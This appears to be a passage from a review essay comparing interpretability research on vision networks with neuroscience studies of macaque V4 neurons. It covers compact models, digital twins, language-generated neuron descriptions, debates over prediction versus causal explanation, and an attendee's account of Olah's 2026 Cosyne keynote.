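The researchers tested the compact models' predictions on the animals in later sessions. For each neuron, they picked the photographs that its model ranked highest out of 500,000. These produced about 2.4 times the average response to random photographs, and images optimized on the model produced about 2.5 times that average.

The optimized images did drive the real cells, which largely answers Olah's doubt for these neurons. But the models had predicted that these images would drive the cells more strongly than the best photographs, and the cells responded about equally to both. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the compact models were overconfident about images unlike natural ones. This is the bias in the algebra above, and it suggests that some of what the optimization added raised only the model's predicted response. Cowley and colleagues recommend searching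 large collections of photographs, as well as optimizing images, to find a cell's preferred image.

Another test is more persuasive because it changes the image so little. The researchers altered a photograph's pixels by only 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the changes that the model predicted would most raise or most lower the cells' responses. The altered photographs look much like the original, yet those meant to excite the cells raised their responses by 84% on average, and those meant to suppress them lowered responses by 33%. A photograph can be altered this slightly in countless ways, and a model that had only learned what accompanies a cell's preferred feature would be unlikely to find changes that work in both directions.

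Tests in an animal confirmed that some V4 neurons behave like dot detectors, but did not examine whether such neurons are excited by four curve-selective cells and inhibited by cells that respond to large edges. The researchers present this wiring as a prediction for experiments that trace or disturb the connections.

The researchers also draw a broader prediction from the compact models, that V4 cells share a common stock of simple features from V1 and V2 and that each cell gets its specialty from how it combines them. Almost all the models had many filters in their first three layers and far fewer from the fourth layer on. The early filters were similar across models, while the later ones differed. When the researchers forced all the neurons' models to share their first three layers, ten filters per layer were enough to outperform ResNet50, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at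 around 50.

The inference assumes that early layers of the model correspond to early areas of the brain. Kohitij Kar, Simon Kornblith and Evelina Fedorenko drew attention to this sort of assumption in 2022, when they argued that AI researchers and neuroscientists mean different things by interpretability. AI researchers want to know how a network's components contribute to its output. Neuroscientists also need the components to correspond to something in the brain, such as an area or a type of cell. The dot detector is well explained in the AI researchers' sense, but neuroscientists would still need to find the cells that correspond to the third-layer filters.

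The compact model might not be the smallest one that works. It uses only convolution, and Cowley and colleagues expect that adding known biological mechanisms, such as normalization or feedback, could shrink it further. A smaller model with normalization might predict the recordings equally well but detect small dots in a different way. We can't tell from size alone which model is closer to V4, because the cortex may not use the fewest possible parts.

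### V4 cells compared with the thread's features

*Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, published in eLife in February 2026, makes a direct comparison with the thread's neurons. Willeke, Restivo, Franke and their colleagues recorded 1,224 neurons from two macaques over 100 sessions. In each session the monkeys saw at least 9,000 grey photographs from ImageNet, for 120 milliseconds each. The team trained a network to predict the responses, used it to generate the image predicted to excite each neuron most, and verified the images in the animals.

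The images contained textures, shapes and sometimes something like an eye, and they fell into groups, including oriented fur, grids and curves. Willeke and colleagues write in their introduction that these groups "closely resemble" the features of early and middle units in image classifiers, citing Olah and colleagues (2020). They take this as a sign that brains and networks share computational principles. Their abstract is more cautious, mentioning only "parallels" that suggest "potential shared encoding strategies". This favourable judgment is one of the few published comparisons neuroscientists have made between the thread's pictures and their own data.

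The optimized images could resemble other classifiers' feature visualizations partly because a classifier helped to make them, a weakness that the wording of the comparison doesn't bring out. A later paper from an overlapping team, which follows the same method for V4, describes the twin as a weighted sum of features from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. If so, each optimized image maximizes a mixture of that classifier's features. The tests in the animals show that the images drive the cells, but a cell might respond just as well to an image with less fur in it. One could check for the classifier's influence by building the twin on a network trained only on recordings, or by comparing groups of highly ranked photographs instead of optimized images.

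The paper is mainly about how V4 is organised. In V1, cells stacked vertically through the cortex tend to prefer the same orientation, and such a stack is called a column. Neuroscientists disagree about whether V4 has columns too. Willeke and colleagues inserted their probes at right angles to the surface, so that each one sampled nearly the full depth of the cortex. Neurons on the same probe often had similar preferred images, as judged by human observers and as measured by computer. In the abstract, they infer "a degree of functional organization" from this. In the introduction, they go further and say that the findings support "a columnar-like organization" in V4, even though they note that they revised the paper to present its conclusions more conservatively.

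### Preferences in words

Olah's group interpreted optimized images by eye, neuron by neuron. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do this for 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. Sophia Sanborn, who also worked on the mouse study, is one of the senior authors. The recordings come from the work in which Franke and Karantzas described cells that one feature excites and another suppresses.

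For each neuron, the researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through a digital twin and kept the 15 predicted to excite it most and, if the neuron was normally active, the 15 predicted to suppress it most. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for every photograph, then condensed the captions into a short description of the neuron's preferences. An image generator made new pictures from the description. The researchers shifted, rotated and resized these pictures to suit the neuron, then used the twin to predict its response. They also made the same adjustments to random photographs.

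The table shows how many neurons had at least one picture that passed the threshold.

| Area | Predicted response in the top 5% | Same, random photographs | Predicted response in the bottom 5% | Same, random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions of V1 cells mentioned oriented edges, fine or coarse patterns, and contrast, though the prompts didn't include what physiologists had found there. Lad and colleagues treat this as a check on the method, since the right answer for V1 was already known. They admit that the descriptions revealed no new kinds of tuning in either area.

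They also think single neurons are easier to interpret than many researchers have assumed, especially when one can search through enough images. That would support the thread's practice of starting with single neurons, but several features of the study make the success rates look better than they are:

- The tests ran on the twin and not on the monkeys, so Olah's doubt applies in full.
- The threshold is fairly low. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 photographs, while the description came from the best 15.
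- The researchers kept only neurons that the twin predicted well, which in V4 meant 52% of those recorded. The rest may be harder to put into words.
- The twin for V4, the captions and the image generator all depend on networks trained on similar photographs, so they may agree with one another about features that matter less to the cell.

Lad and colleagues discuss the first, second and fourth of these problems. The random photographs show that the descriptions contain information about the twin's preferences, but they don't show whether that information holds for images unlike those in ImageNet.

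A description in words also identifies what a neuron responds to, which bears on the thread's claim about features, but unlike Cowley's circuit, it doesn't explain how the neuron computes its response. Someone could accurately describe the dot detector as preferring a few small dots without knowing that it works by overlapping curves.

### Prediction and explanation

Neuroscientists have taken up prediction, while machine learning researchers have taken up causal explanation. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter about this exchange, quotes *Zoom In* on spending thousands of hours tracing neurons and their connections, and says that neuroscientists responded enthusiastically. The essay's writer doubts that researchers in either field will get what they want.

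The argument against relying on prediction uses the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. A program could use the headaches to predict relief, but if a patient takes a painkiller for the headache, the relief remains and the prediction fails. A causal explanation has to keep working when someone intervenes. By this standard, predicting recorded responses well isn't enough. The altered photographs that Cowley's team showed to monkeys are a stronger test because they were interventions on the image, but learning about the mechanism would require intervening on the cells as well.

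The argument against circuits is that to understand one fully, a researcher may in the worst case have to silence every possible combination of its neurons, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 54 filters in the dot detector's third layer have 2⁵⁴ combinations, or about 18 quadrillion. The writer calls such barriers "insurmountable".

A researcher can still learn something useful about a circuit without the exhaustive search that the worst case requires. Cowley and colleagues removed the least important filter at each step, which takes at most 54 + 53 + … + 1 = 1,485 tests, and were left with about ten filters whose workings they could then explain. This shortcut carries no guarantee, since removing the filters in another order might have left a different set.

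The writer also warns of "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. This is a serious problem for researchers who rely on deletion alone. Reading the weights gives some protection, because researchers must then show that the parts produce the function as well as affect it. These criticisms apply to circuit research on all kinds of networks. The writer quotes *Zoom In*, which is about vision, but doesn't examine any of the thread's circuits.

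The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* raises a related fear that AI tools will give neuroscience "prediction without compression". The fear is about large models of neural recordings in general, and Cowley's compact models are a reasonable answer to it, at least for V4.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares the two kinds of interpretability and only partly supports Olah's view. It agrees with him that noise is a problem only for neuroscientists. But research on superposition and sparse coding suggests that artificial networks have more tangled representations than brains do, which may make them harder to interpret. Traditional comparisons between species or stages of development are also hard to apply to artificial networks, because they have no real inheritance. This judgment, too, is about artificial networks in general.

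Two essays listed by The Transmitter disagree about whether to call networks "model organisms", given that networks and brains lack a shared evolutionary history. The essay against the term, linked from *The big picture* page, argues that it ignores evolutionary history and could distort research funding. The essay in favour, listed on the *AI in neuroscience* page, concedes that nobody built these systems to explain the brain but recommends perturbing and evolving them until they help explain it.

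### Olah at Cosyne

In 2026 Olah made his case to neuroscientists in the keynote at Cosyne in Lisbon, which had 1,366 attendees. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, so the account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* relies on one attendee's notes and memory.

He spoke mainly about language models. He described patterns of activity that stand for concepts, including emotions, and said engineers can strengthen or weaken these patterns. He repeatedly told the audience that neuroscientists could help AI researchers understand what they were making. He also said they had "two to three years" to influence the effects of AI, which exasperated the attendee.

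The talk seems to have gone badly. The audience applauded an openly hostile question, and people posted jokes about the talk in the conference chat. We can infer little from this about what they thought of circuits, because the account doesn't include the question, and the attendee's complaints were about Olah's tone and his reading of the audience.

The attendee was friendlier about the science, calling the results of the earlier vision work "very cool". The attendee wrote that visual features were probably the easiest to interpret because pictures can "simply make sense", and saw the concepts in language models as a fairly short step from the object neurons of older vision networks. But the attendee added that both brains and artificial networks are hard to understand because information in them tends to be spread over many units.

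The attendee ended by saying that a biologist couldn't understand a radio in 2002 and a neuroscientist couldn't understand a microprocessor in 2017, but that the answer for a chatbot is "Maybe?" Neuroscientists' methods may suit a language model better than a radio or a processor because a language model may be closer to a brain.
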